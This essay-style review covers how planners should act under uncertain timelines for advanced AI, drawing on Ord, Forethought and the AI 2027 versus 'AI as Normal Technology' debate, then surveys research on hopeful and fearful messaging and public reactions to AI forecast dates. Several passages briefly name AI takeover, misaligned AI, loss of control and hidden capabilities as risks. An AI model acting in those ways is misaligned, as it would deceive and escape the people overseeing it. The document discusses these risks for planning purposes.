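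A six-year programme has about a 70% chance of finishing in time if it starts today, and about a 54% chance if it starts in three years. A planner who treats the median forecast of year 10 as the arrival date will see no harm in waiting, because the programme would end before then either way, in year 6 or year 9.

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord uses the same reasoning to defend slow projects. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought there wasn't time for another. He now estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the planning, the writing and the wait for readers. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value he would otherwise expect from it, which is a good reason to start the book but not to delay it.

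A project that isn't finished in time may still be useful. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* points out that people could hand an unfinished research agenda to AI systems able to continue it. This could save some theoretical work, provided the AI does the research honestly and there is time to use the results, but it wouldn't help a ministry whose inspectors are halfway through their training.

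### Which timelines to plan for

Which work is most useful depends on when advanced AI arrives. A new doctoral programme could train many of the people who deal with it if it arrives in twenty years, but would produce no graduates in time if it arrives in two.

Ord thinks people should spread their efforts over the whole range of plausible dates. His 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. He rejects waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because he expects it to last until transformative AI arrives, when only crude responses will be possible. He wants governments and universities to put more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would suggest, since that is when they would be least prepared.

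He also suspects that many people who already work on AI safety are betting on the early arrival of advanced AI, rather than just hedging against it. They may neglect projects that grow slowly, such as Giving What We Can, the charity pledge organisation he co-founded in 2009, which more than 10,000 people have since joined. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

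If advanced AI arrived late, the world would have changed by then. Ord imagines a 2035 in which different companies lead AI, unemployment is high and China has perhaps invaded Taiwan. He therefore favours work that doesn't depend heavily on today's politicians and companies. He also warns safety advocates against claims that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happened for years.

The main objection to this balanced approach is that work aimed at early arrival may achieve more. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes how likely a timeline is from "leverage", which is how much good a given strategy would do if that timeline came true. A planner should multiply the two, so an unlikely early date can deserve more attention than a likely late one.

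There are good reasons to think that each person's work on AI risk achieves more if AI arrives early. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so each extra person may matter more, and the risk of an AI takeover may be higher. It may also be easier to work on a danger that is close and concrete. In an interview with Wiblin, Ord agrees that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he still wants a balance of work on short and long timelines.

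The results depend heavily on the size of this advantage. *Timelines to what?* uses estimates from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of when the important decisions about AI will fall. He puts roughly 15% of their importance before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later. Relative to work on the middle period, the essay then counts work on the earliest period three times as heavily and work on the latest a third as heavily. After this weighting, the years before 2029 deserve about 44% of the attention and the years after 2036 about 13%.

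Those multipliers come from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and the essay warns that they could be totally wrong. If we use 1.5 and two-thirds instead, the earliest period gets about 24% and the latest about 28%, which reverses their order of priority even though the forecast is the same.

The Forethought note, which its authors call rough, also argues that people have overlooked the expected value of the future in each scenario. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the surviving world would go well. Focusing on early dates is therefore less valuable if a hurried transition to advanced AI would leave a worse world even without a takeover. Nobody has good measurements of any of this, and planners using the 44% estimate should keep in mind that it can easily drop to 24%.

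The argument matters most to people who could do several kinds of work. A computer security expert can help most on short timelines by securing a laboratory now, whatever the ideal worldwide split of effort. A foundation with a large budget can fund both that work and the doctoral programme.

### Measures that help on any timeline

Planners can avoid some of this dispute by choosing measures that would help whenever advanced AI arrives. In November 2025, the *AI 2027* team and two of its best-known critics, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides supported independent safety audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. They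 also wanted governments to watch for a company secretly using AI to rapidly improve its own AI.

Both sides also forecast that "strong AGI", able to do virtually everything top humans can, would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* writers only barely agreed, since their median dates ranged from 2030 to 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect strong AGI any time soon. The case for audits and whistleblower protection doesn't depend on which side's timeline is right.

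Measures like these can be too weak. An auditor might discover that a company has lost control of an AI system, but someone must also have the power and the technical means to stop the system. A government that adopts only the measures everyone accepts may therefore be underprepared for the early, dangerous scenarios that *AI 2027* describes.

### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect AI to change the world as profoundly as electricity did, but over decades. In their view, AI does good or harm when people put it to use, so there will be many opportunities to intervene between an advance in the laboratory and its effects on society. In a slide presentation with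 the same title, Narayanan sums up the state of preparation for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we’re on track."

Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like the one at the start of this section. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no comparable record or model exists for AI catastrophe, so forecasters rely on personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

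In the simplest version of the model, this disagreement matters less than they suggest. If one forecaster says 0.5% and another says 50%, the best budgets are 1.8 and 11.0 units, so a hundredfold difference in forecasts produces a sixfold difference in budgets. Their stronger objection is that nobody knows whether some precautions would reduce or increase the risk, and the model can't help a planner who doesn't know the sign of k.

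Their main example is nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. This might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also leave many businesses and public services relying on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if defenders had relied on keeping a dangerous model secret, a single leak could leave them without any other protection.

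Resilience means preparing hospitals, software companies and laboratories for attacks wherever they come from. For example, firms that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would hinder a bioterrorist whether or not AI had helped. Narayanan and Kapoor call many such policies "no regret" because the policies would help whatever happens with AI. They admit that other resilience policies, such as promoting openly available models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue those cautiously and be ready to change course.

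*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) argues that a precaution is drastic, and needs more justification, if it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, if it restricts companies when somebody else would commit the harm, or if a president can impose it without the usual democratic process. It cites as a warning the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which officials feared would help criminals. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

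They don't object to every restriction. They accept that early testing of a new model could give defenders time to prepare, and they consider export controls on chips a modest step. But they think adversaries can match the leading models within months, so restrictions would give defenders little extra time unless governments kept tightening them.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

In its reply to the original essay, the AI Futures Project says it expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting systems would overwhelm defences built for ordinary criminals. Better defensive AI would give no protection if both the attacker's and the defender's AI systems were misaligned, pursuing goals their developers had not intended.

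The group also doubts that people will adopt AI slowly enough to provide many opportunities to intervene. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without a formal decision by a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted that many people can use a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Both figures are old now, and neither shows how quickly an army or an AI company would adopt a much more capable system.

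The sharpest exchange is about what Narayanan and Kapoor call "speculative" risks, which further evidence might show to be zero. They include catastrophic misalignment and the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth until better measurements brought the estimate close to zero. They contrast these risks with nuclear war, where they think further observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty.

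The AI Futures Project replies that nuclear war isn't so different. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. More broadly, the group argues that planners who are very uncertain about a danger should not act as if they were certain of safety. It compares Narayanan and Kapoor's position to that of some commentators in early March 2020, who considered a COVID-19 pandemic too speculative to worry about because the virus had not yet spread widely outside China.

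This is partly unfair, as the AI Futures Project half acknowledges by saying that the essay doesn't explicitly recommend ignoring such risks and that it is offering an interpretation. Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on AI risks and stronger defences, some of which would also help against misaligned AI. The COVID comparison also supports some precautions better than others. If the virus had died out, closing every school in early March 2020 would have been a much more harmful mistake than ordering masks and tests.

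In the model, when a risk is speculative, finding out whether it is real can be valuable. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true risk is zero and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The average risk is 2%, so a planner who must act now should spend 4.6 units, for an expected total cost of 6.6. If research could settle the question first, she would spend 9.2 units only if the risk was real, and her expected cost before paying for the research would fall to 1.1. The research is therefore worth up to 5.5 units to her.

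This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's wish to reduce uncertainty, but only if research gives an answer early enough to act on. Astronomers had until 2032 to find out whether the asteroid would hit Earth. Ord expects no such notice with AI. If he is right, a planner who waits for the research before preparing will have no answer and no defences in place when they are needed.

The AI Futures Project also asks what people should do if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace and the crisis is 25, 50 or even 200 years away. It points to antibiotic resistance and the shortage of housing in large cities, which would be easier to deal with if people had acted decades ago. A distant danger is harder to foresee and prevent, which justifies spending less on it now but rarely justifies spending nothing.

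Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the reply point by point. They wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it mostly failed to address their view because it treated AI's ability to improve itself as the central question. They think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, in institutions and the physical world, so an AI couldn't remove them by improving itself. For the same reason, they see little room for a compromise between the two views and say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale".

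A planner has to choose a budget before she knows which side is right. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps "75% allies", and many of the defences they want would waste only money if unneeded. A planner who gives both views some weight should fund plenty of those. Restrictions are harder to judge, because the two sides disagree about whether they would make the world safer.

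Resilience, the defence Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, is also slow to build, and the work has barely begun. They concede that it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and that the American government is bad at all of this. In the lead-time example, a six-year programme has about a 30% chance of finishing too late. Delaying AI by six months would lower that chance to 27%, while delaying the programme by three years would raise it to 46%.

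## How hopeful and alarming messages affect motivation

A forecast may justify a budget of 7.8 units, but people still need the motivation to do the work. Campaigners and health officials have long disagreed about whether hope or alarm motivates people better. Researchers have tested this mainly with messages about climate change, vaccination and COVID-19, and nearly always on students or members of the public, so applying their results to professional AI planners requires some care.

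### Why good news could work either way

Someone who reads that global carbon emissions have stopped growing might decide that the problem is under control and do less about it, or decide that action works and do more.

*Can you picture it* (Troy et al., 2025) describes a disagreement among researchers about frightening messages on climate change. Some warn that these messages make the problem look insurmountable and leave people feeling helpless. Others think people need to stay aware of the threat, because reassurance can give them a false sense of security.

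*Hopium or empowering hope* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) discusses a theory that hope helps people cope with stress in two ways. It can encourage them to work on the problem, or it can just make them feel better, which reduces the pressure to act. People who distrust this second kind of hope call it "hopium".

In the budget model, good news about the danger lowers p, the probability of an accident, and so lowers the best budget. Good news about precautions raises k, the effectiveness of spending, which can raise the best budget. For example, a planner who faces a 20% risk of losing 1,000 units but thinks k is only 0.005 should spend nothing, because even the first unit would save no more than it costs. If she learns that k is 0.5, she should spend 9.2 units.

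Further good news can lower the budget again. If k turns out to be 1, she should spend only 5.3 units, because removing most of the danger now takes less money. A planner who relaxes after good news is therefore complacent only if she relaxes more than the news justifies.

### News of progress

In 2014, global carbon emissions did not grow, for the first time in 40 years. *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) tested whether hearing about such progress would encourage people to do more.

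In an initial survey of 574 people, those with stronger negative emotions about climate change were much more motivated to reduce emissions and more confident that action could succeed. Hopeful emotions had a much weaker relationship with both.

In the main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about the world's progress in cutting emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to act than those who read the pessimistic one. The optimistic message also did not make people more confident that action could succeed, which was the main way it was expected to help.

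Hornsey and Fielding concluded that the worry about complacency was justified. But they compared good news with bad news, so the bad news may have caused some of the difference by raising motivation. The participants may also have responded sensibly. If emissions are growing more slowly than people feared, the danger is a little smaller, and someone who then wants to do slightly less may still be doing enough. To show complacency in the stricter sense, researchers would have to ask people how likely and how bad they thought the harm was, and then show that these people did less than their own answers justified.

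The optimistic message resembled a forecast of a favourable outcome, since it reported that the world was already reducing the danger. News like this doesn't depend on anything the reader does.

### What people are hopeful about

Geiger and colleagues combined the results of 46 studies of hope and engagement with climate change. Their definition of engagement included intentions, support for policies and looking for information, as well as actual behaviour.

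On average, more hopeful people were slightly more engaged, with a correlation of 0.18 (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). But the correlation depended heavily on what people were hopeful about. It was 0.40 among people who felt hopeful about actions they could take themselves, alone or with others, and −0.40 among those whose hope came from thinking that climate change wasn't a serious problem or would go away without human help. For hope about climate change in general, it was only 0.13.

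A correlation can't show that hope causes action, because action may also cause hope. *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (Marlon, Bloodhart and colleagues, 2019) describes interviews with people on a climate march. Some had felt no hope until they arrived and saw how many others felt as they did. Others still had no hope and marched out of a sense of duty.

Experiments avoid this problem by giving hopeful material to some people and comparing them with others who didn't get it. Geiger and colleagues found 33 attempts to raise hope in this way, and the average effect on engagement was tiny, at 0.08 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who got the hopeful material would be more engaged about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the material did nothing.

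| What the hopeful material did | Number tested | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described conditions staying as they are if people act | 3 | −0.19 | −0.39 to 0.01 |
| Combined several approaches | 8 | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.16 |
| Suggested that society could deal with climate change | 12 | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Stressed how important the problem is | 6 | 0.12 | −0.02 to 0.25 |
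| Suggested that the reader's own actions could count | 2 | 0.18 | −0.02 to 0.39 |
| Took people through a training programme or simulation | 2 | 0.49 | 0.31 to 0.68 |
| All | 33 | 0.08 | 0.002 to 0.17 |

The most common approach was to suggest that society could deal with the problem, for example by describing new policies, solar panels or climate marches. This made almost no difference in either direction, which counts against both the view that hopeful messages motivate people and the view that they make people complacent. The results for training programmes and simulations look much better, but they come from two studies without control groups. The researchers compared participants before and after the activity, so we can't tell how much of the change the activity caused.

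It isn't clear that hope was the reason these attempts succeeded. After Geiger and colleagues set aside one extreme result, the attempts that raised hope the most did not raise engagement the most. People who are told that a government agency will probably listen to their comments might write in because they now see a point in it, whether or not they feel more hopeful.

The effect also varied a lot around the average. Geiger and colleagues estimated that in a new setting it could plausibly fall between −0.31 and 0.48, so some hopeful messages could discourage people and others could be quite useful. Nearly all the experiments measured engagement immediately, and only three of the 24 measured it later, although campaigners usually want hope to keep people engaged for years.

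Marlon and colleagues tried to separate useful hope from the useless kind. In 2013 they asked Americans who accepted that global warming was happening what made them hopeful or doubtful that people could reduce it. They sorted the answers into four groups:

- Constructive hope comes from seeing other people act or become more aware of the problem.
- False hope is the belief that God or nature will solve the problem without human help.
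- Constructive doubt is the worry that people could solve the problem but won't do enough.
- Fatalistic doubt is the belief that nothing humans do can make a difference.

In a second survey, of 1,310 people, those with more constructive hope or constructive doubt were more supportive of climate policies and more willing to take political action. Those with more false hope or fatalistic doubt were less supportive and less willing to act. People can be hopeful or doubtful and still be engaged, as long as they think the outcome depends on what humans do.

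This may help explain why Hornsey and Fielding's good news worked badly. Marlon and colleagues advise campaigners to describe the efforts people are making now, because news of progress already made can weaken some people's motivation. Their own evidence for this is indirect, since both their studies were surveys.

### Whether feelings lead to action

People often don't do what they intend to do. In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, Kube, Huhn and Menzel (2025) gave German participants a climate version of Sharot's disputed belief-updating task, in which the news was scientific projections of various harms from climate change. They then looked at what participants reported doing some weeks later.

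Four weeks later, 407 of them answered 50 questions about behaviour such as saving energy and avoiding waste. Those who had learned more from good news than from bad reported slightly less environmentally friendly behaviour, even after the researchers controlled for their initial behaviour. A person whose leaning towards good news was one standard deviation above average scored about a tenth of a standard deviation lower (β = −0.102). This tendency explained only about an additional 1% of the variation in behaviour.

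This is weak evidence that optimism leads to inaction. Kube and colleagues preregistered the study but not this analysis. Their earlier study found no link, but it had only 109 participants and used only seven questions about behaviour, which didn't measure it consistently. Kube and colleagues suspect that people who favour good news feel less urgency, but their data couldn't test this.

Partway through the task, each participant also watched a video. Some videos described the threats from climate change, with or without advice on what to do. None of the videos changed behaviour overall, but after the threatening ones, women reported more environmentally friendly behaviour than before and men reported less. Kube and colleagues suggest that men may react defiantly when they feel pushed. That's possible, but the evidence is too weak to build a theory on, because only a quarter of the participants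 were men and the men who improved most had watched part of *Bend It Like Beckham*, a comedy about football.

At least one experiment favours optimism. In *Optimistic Environmental Messaging Increases State Optimism and in vivo Pro-environmental Behavior*, MacKinnon, Davis and Arnocky (2022) gave 140 North American adults one of two invented magazine articles. The optimistic one described successes such as saving endangered species. Participants could then donate their one-dollar payment to the World Wildlife Fund, and could give an email address to join a fictitious environmental group.

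People who read the optimistic article felt more optimistic, and more optimistic people were somewhat more likely to donate or sign up. MacKinnon and colleagues multiplied these two links to estimate an increase of about two percentage points in donations and three in sign-ups. They didn't report a simple comparison of how many readers of each article donated. Only 17 people donated their dollar, so a few different decisions could have changed the result.

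The other article described environmental decline as inevitable and told readers that the time for action had passed. In Marlon and colleagues' terms, MacKinnon and colleagues compared hope with fatalistic doubt, and it's hardly surprising if people give less to a cause they have just read is lost. So the experiment doesn't show that optimism works better than an urgent warning that leaves people something to do.

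*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports a far larger test, which measured effort as well as opinions. Researchers tried 11 expert-suggested approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Provoking negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information the most, by 12.1%. To measure effort, the researchers let people do a dull task to have real trees planted. None of the approaches increased tree planting, and several reduced it.

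In *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues, 2025), people planted trees by doing a dull task. For each tree, they had to go through a page of 60 numbers and pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. They could plant up to eight trees and stop whenever they liked.

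Cutler and colleagues tried the same 11 approaches with a different task. In each round, 3,055 people from six countries chose between resting for a small donation to charity and clicking boxes quickly for a larger one. The required speed was between 50% and 95% of each person's maximum. The money went to a climate charity in half the rounds and a food charity in the other half, which helped show whether an approach encouraged climate action in particular or just made people more willing to work.

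Two approaches consistently increased people's effort for the climate. One made climate change feel closer, and the other presented climate action as patriotic and as a way to protect people's way of life. The alarming message, which relied on negative emotion, made people most willing to spread the word but did not reliably increase their effort.

### Hope during the pandemic

Climate experiments usually have people read about a danger that seems distant, whereas people in spring 2020 were reading about a virus they might catch that week.

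In *Effects of Prosocial and Hope-Promoting Communication Strategies on COVID-19 Worry*, Scharnetzki, Waterston and colleagues (2023) gave 901 American adults information from a public health website. One group also received a hopeful passage explaining that lockdowns and distancing had worked, infections and deaths were falling, and people were gaining control of the problem.

People who read the hopeful passage were more worried about catching COVID-19 than those who read only the plain information, by 0.26 standard deviations, although the researchers had expected it to reassure them. They were also more willing to get vaccinated if a vaccine became available, by 0.22 standard deviations, and the researchers' analysis suggested that the extra worry caused this. But they were no more willing to follow the 14 precautions in force at the time, such as wearing masks.

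So the hopeful message increased motivation for one action, apparently by making people more afraid. Perhaps the mention of lockdowns and deaths reminded them of the danger. Whatever the reason, writers can't assume that a message will have the emotional effect they intended.

In *Motivational factors were more important than perceived risk or optimism for compliance*, Sætrevik and Bjørkheim (2022) analysed a survey of 4,083 people in Norway from the first weeks of the Covid-19 lockdown. They had predicted that optimists would comply less with the rules, but optimists complied slightly more. Optimism explained only about 2% of the differences in compliance. People who thought the risk was higher complied very slightly less, if anything, but the effect was negligible.

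The survey counted trust in other people and confidence in the health service as part of optimism, and trust in official advice as part of compliance. Some of the small positive link between optimism and compliance may therefore reflect a general tendency to trust. Belief that the rules would protect others was much more strongly linked to compliance, explaining 32% of the differences, though the true figure may be lower because the compliance score already included a question about this belief. Even so, believing that the rules worked seems to have mattered more than feeling frightened or cheerful.

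### What fear appeals need in order to work

A fear appeal is a message that describes a serious threat in order to persuade people to do something about it. The best-known theory of how such messages work is the extended parallel process model, which Marlon and colleagues use in discussing climate change.

In this model, people first judge whether the threat is serious and likely to affect them. If they decide it isn't, they ignore the message. If they are frightened, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. They try to control the danger if they believe both, but otherwise they are still frightened and try to control the fear instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists ways they do this, such as avoiding the subject, rejecting the message or playing down the threat.

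An engineer at an AI company might learn that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal the company's best model. If she also has a list of poorly protected servers and permission to fix them, she will probably start fixing them. If the decision belongs to executives who won't return her calls, the same evidence and roughly the same fear may lead her to avoid the subject or decide that the warning was exaggerated.

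The model also explains MacKinnon and colleagues' result without assuming that optimism has any special effect. Their pessimistic article described a serious threat as unstoppable, and the model predicts that this combination makes people give up.

Researchers still disagree about how well fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that critics think these messages make people defensive and succeed only in rare cases, while defenders say they improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Among institutions, the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

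Much of the recent argument is about the frightening pictures on cigarette packets. According to *Change of risk behaviour in young people*, the psychologist Gerjo Kok and his colleagues argued that a threatening message changes behaviour only when people are confident they can do what it recommends. They weren't persuaded by the apparently good results for the pictures, because the studies hadn't accounted for that confidence. Several other researchers quickly replied that Kok's team had interpreted the evidence one-sidedly.

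It is hard to tell how hopeful and alarming messages affect motivation, partly because researchers rarely measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved people's attitudes to vaccination and intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies recorded whether people got vaccinated. In that study, people learned about tetanus from a flipchart, and adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many had the vaccine.

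One null result is weak evidence, but it fits the tree-planting experiment. Alarming messages change what people think and say more easily than what they do.

### Wishes and obstacles

People's own thoughts about the future also affect their motivation. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen distinguishes positive expectations from positive fantasies. A graduate who expects to find a good job thinks she is likely to get one, usually because she has done well before. A graduate who fantasises about a good job enjoys imagining that she already has it, however likely that is. Oettingen's research links positive expectations with more effort and positive fantasies with less, perhaps because people who have already enjoyed imagining success feel less need to work for it.

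The distinction between expecting success and picturing it matters for AI planners because a forecast is an expectation. A researcher who gives her project a 75% chance of success may work hard because the effort seems worthwhile. She may not work hard if she spends her time picturing the conference talk she will give afterwards.

Oettingen's remedy is a technique called mental contrasting. *Effects of mental contrasting on sleep and associations with stress* describes how a person names an important and feasible wish, vividly imagines the best outcome, and then identifies and imagines the main inner obstacle to achieving it. This is meant to connect the wish with the obstacle, so that the person sees the obstacle as something to overcome.

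People often combine mental contrasting with an "implementation intention", a plan in the form "if this happens, I will do that". *Mind wandering via mental contrasting as a tool for behavior change*, written by researchers who developed the combination, explains that even committed people can slip back into old habits, and that tying a plan to a particular situation helps prevent this.

The team with the hidden-capabilities test could try it. Its members want a working test by June, and they imagine the laboratory using it on the new model in July. Then they admit their main obstacle, which is that they enjoy adding features and put off checking whether the existing ones work. Their plan might be "if anyone proposes a new feature before June, we will run the full test first".

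Wang, Wang and Gai (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*, pooled 24 results from 21 studies with 15,907 participants. People who used the combined technique did better at reaching their goals by about a third of a standard deviation (0.336). A randomly chosen person who used it would do better than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 59% of the time. The effect was larger when an experimenter guided people through the exercise (0.465) than when they followed written instructions (0.277).

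A smaller analysis of seven studies on health found a similar effect, 0.28. Wang and colleagues warn that the true effect may be smaller than their estimate, because they found signs that journals had published successful studies more readily than unsuccessful ones. Their estimate is still about four times the average effect of the hopeful climate messages, but the comparison is rough because people in these studies were usually pursuing their own goals.

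When the students Buehler studied predicted their finishing dates, they rarely thought about what might go wrong. Mental contrasting makes people consider at least one obstacle, though it's meant to help them finish the work rather than predict when they will finish.

### Expecting the worst as a way of preparing

Some people prepare well by expecting to fail, a strategy the psychologists Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor called defensive pessimism. For example, a student with a good record who is anxious about an exam tells herself she will probably do badly, goes through everything that could go wrong, and studies hard to prevent it.

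*Psychometric characteristics and factorial structures of the Defensive Pessimism Questionnaire* notes that ordinary and defensive pessimists both expect bad outcomes, but ordinary pessimists are passive, while defensive pessimists think about what may happen and plan for it. Norem has argued that people who imagine bad outcomes at length tend to imagine good ones at length too. If so, defensive pessimism has something in common with mental contrasting.

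Later studies give qualified support to defensive pessimism as a way to stay motivated. *Understanding the role of stress, personality and coping on learning motivation* surveyed university students during the pandemic and found that anxious students who relied heavily on defensive pessimism were as motivated to learn as highly optimistic students. The study included only defensive pessimists who were very satisfied with their courses, to exclude people whose pessimism reflected bad results. This criterion was sensible, but it also selected the people for whom the strategy was most likely to be working.

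*Associations between Profiles of Self-Esteem and Achievement Goals* summarises earlier research as showing that defensive pessimism usually helps students academically in the short term but harms their emotional health in the long run. This could be a problem for people who work on AI risk, who might have to keep up the same state of mind for twenty years, far longer than a student facing an exam.

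Defensive pessimism also requires people to expect worse results than their record supports. That may be harmless when a student predicts her own grade, because nobody else relies on the prediction. But when a safety researcher gives a government an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, other people will use it to set budgets, and it would mislead them if she had raised or lowered it to keep herself working. She can still imagine the worst in detail without claiming that it is likely.

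### Planners who already take the risk seriously

Most of the people in these experiments were not especially committed to the problem they read about. Geiger and colleagues found only one study of climate activists and two of environmental educators, too few to show whether hope affects committed people differently. A professional who has read about AI risk for years is unlikely to change much after one more article.

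She also has a salary, colleagues and deadlines that keep her working on days when she feels little urgency, which should make her less sensitive to the mood of the latest news. But her decisions affect more people. A slight loss of motivation does little harm when it leads a member of the public to leave the heating on, but when it leads an official like Piet to turn down a programme at the end of an exhausting budget round, a whole country goes without it.

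Much of the work of preparing for advanced AI risk is tedious. Checking access logs, writing inspection rules and rerunning failed tests all take long periods of effort that nobody else notices, whereas sharing an article takes moments. An organisation that judges its warnings by how widely people share them could easily conclude that the warnings are working while the logs remain unchecked.

Fear appeal theory suggests that a warning's effect on planners depends on what they can do about it. The AI Futures Project was alarmed by METR's report and quickly proposed a pause, which fits the idea that frightened people act when they can see something to do. But the group had spent years thinking about that situation, and a single episode can't show how other planners would react. A ministry official who read the same report but had no authority over any AI company might reasonably feel that she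 could do nothing.

The distinction between hope that the problem will go away and hope about one's own work is probably the finding that carries over best to AI planning. "AI will probably turn out fine" and "your inspectors could be ready in three years" are both optimistic, but they affect a planner's motivation very differently. The evidence is mostly correlational, though it comes from several countries and the difference is large.

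However, hope about one's own work is also prone to the planning fallacy. The official most enthusiastic about having inspectors ready in three years may be the one who underestimates how long their training will take. Discouraging her would be a mistake, but her ministry should base its completion date on how long similar programmes have taken.

None of these experiments can settle whether people respond to good news more strongly than the change in risk justifies, which is the main accusation against optimistic forecasts. In the budget model, a planner who lowers her estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% should cut her spending by 15%. The researchers recorded motivation, intentions or small acts such as giving away a dollar, but they didn't ask people for a probability and a budget. We therefore can't tell whether someone who became less worried reduced her efforts by 15%, by half or not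 at all.

The small average effect of hopeful messages suggests that a little good news rarely makes people stop acting altogether. But most of those messages were short, and on average they raised hope by only about a third of a standard deviation. A planner who becomes convinced that advanced AI is thirty years away has changed her mind far more than that. She may also still think the danger is just as great but no longer urgent, a reaction that studies of messages about progress on emissions don't test.

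## How people respond to forecast dates for advanced AI

At least one experiment has directly tested whether forecasts affect people's sense of urgency, by giving them different dates for the arrival of powerful AI. People given an early date mostly didn't worry more or want more done than those given a later one, contrary to what we would expect if late forecasts made people relax.

### An experiment with three dates

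In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. They randomly assigned respondents to four groups. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no forecast. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), a notice from Menon's university, UC Merced, gives the abstract of their paper in The Journal of Politics.

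UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a study in which participants read passages where experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace many kinds of worker, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were and how much they worried about losing work. They also said whether they supported policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

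Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think about near events concretely and distant ones abstractly. Losing a job in 2026 should therefore feel more real than losing one in 2060. But shorter timelines generally did not increase people's concern about job loss or their support for any of the policies. Pooled together, the three groups that had read a forecast were modestly more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but wanted the same policies.

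Accounts of the study disagree about which date worried people most. The university's article says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but it also says that only the 2060 date significantly raised their worry. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* says the 2060 date worried people more than the 2026 date did.

The abstract contradicts the first of these claims, at least as a general result. The 2060 finding is compatible with the abstract but doesn't show that the 2060 forecast worried people more than the 2026 one. Suppose the 2060 forecast raised worry by 4 points, the 2026 forecast raised it by 3, and any rise below 3.5 could easily be due to chance. Only the 2060 result would be significant, but the one-point difference between the two could also easily be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that the early date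 did not worry people more than the late one.

Participants also barely changed their minds about when automation would happen. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to hearing an early date, and they may respond very differently once they believe it.

The study was also about jobs. Someone who expects AI to replace nurses might oppose a universal basic income for reasons unrelated to timing, and preventing an AI takeover would require different policies. Participants read one short passage, whereas a minister who hears an early date from her scientific adviser can ask for the evidence, argue about it and hear the date again next month.

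### Why the early date had so little effect

Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than 2026. When they ran the survey, 2026 was less than two years away, and most people's workplaces looked much as they always had.

Another possibility is that people already expected an early date. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a report on a series of American surveys, suggests that in 2023 the typical adult expected the first AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five.

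These explanations don't fit together well, because somebody who expects AGI within two years shouldn't find 2026 hard to believe. But many people probably had no settled idea of what the terms meant, since they expected AGI three years before human-level AI. Other surveys get very different answers. In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025), a survey of 1,026 people in Sweden, only 28.4% expected AGI at all, and they most often thought it was more than twenty years away.

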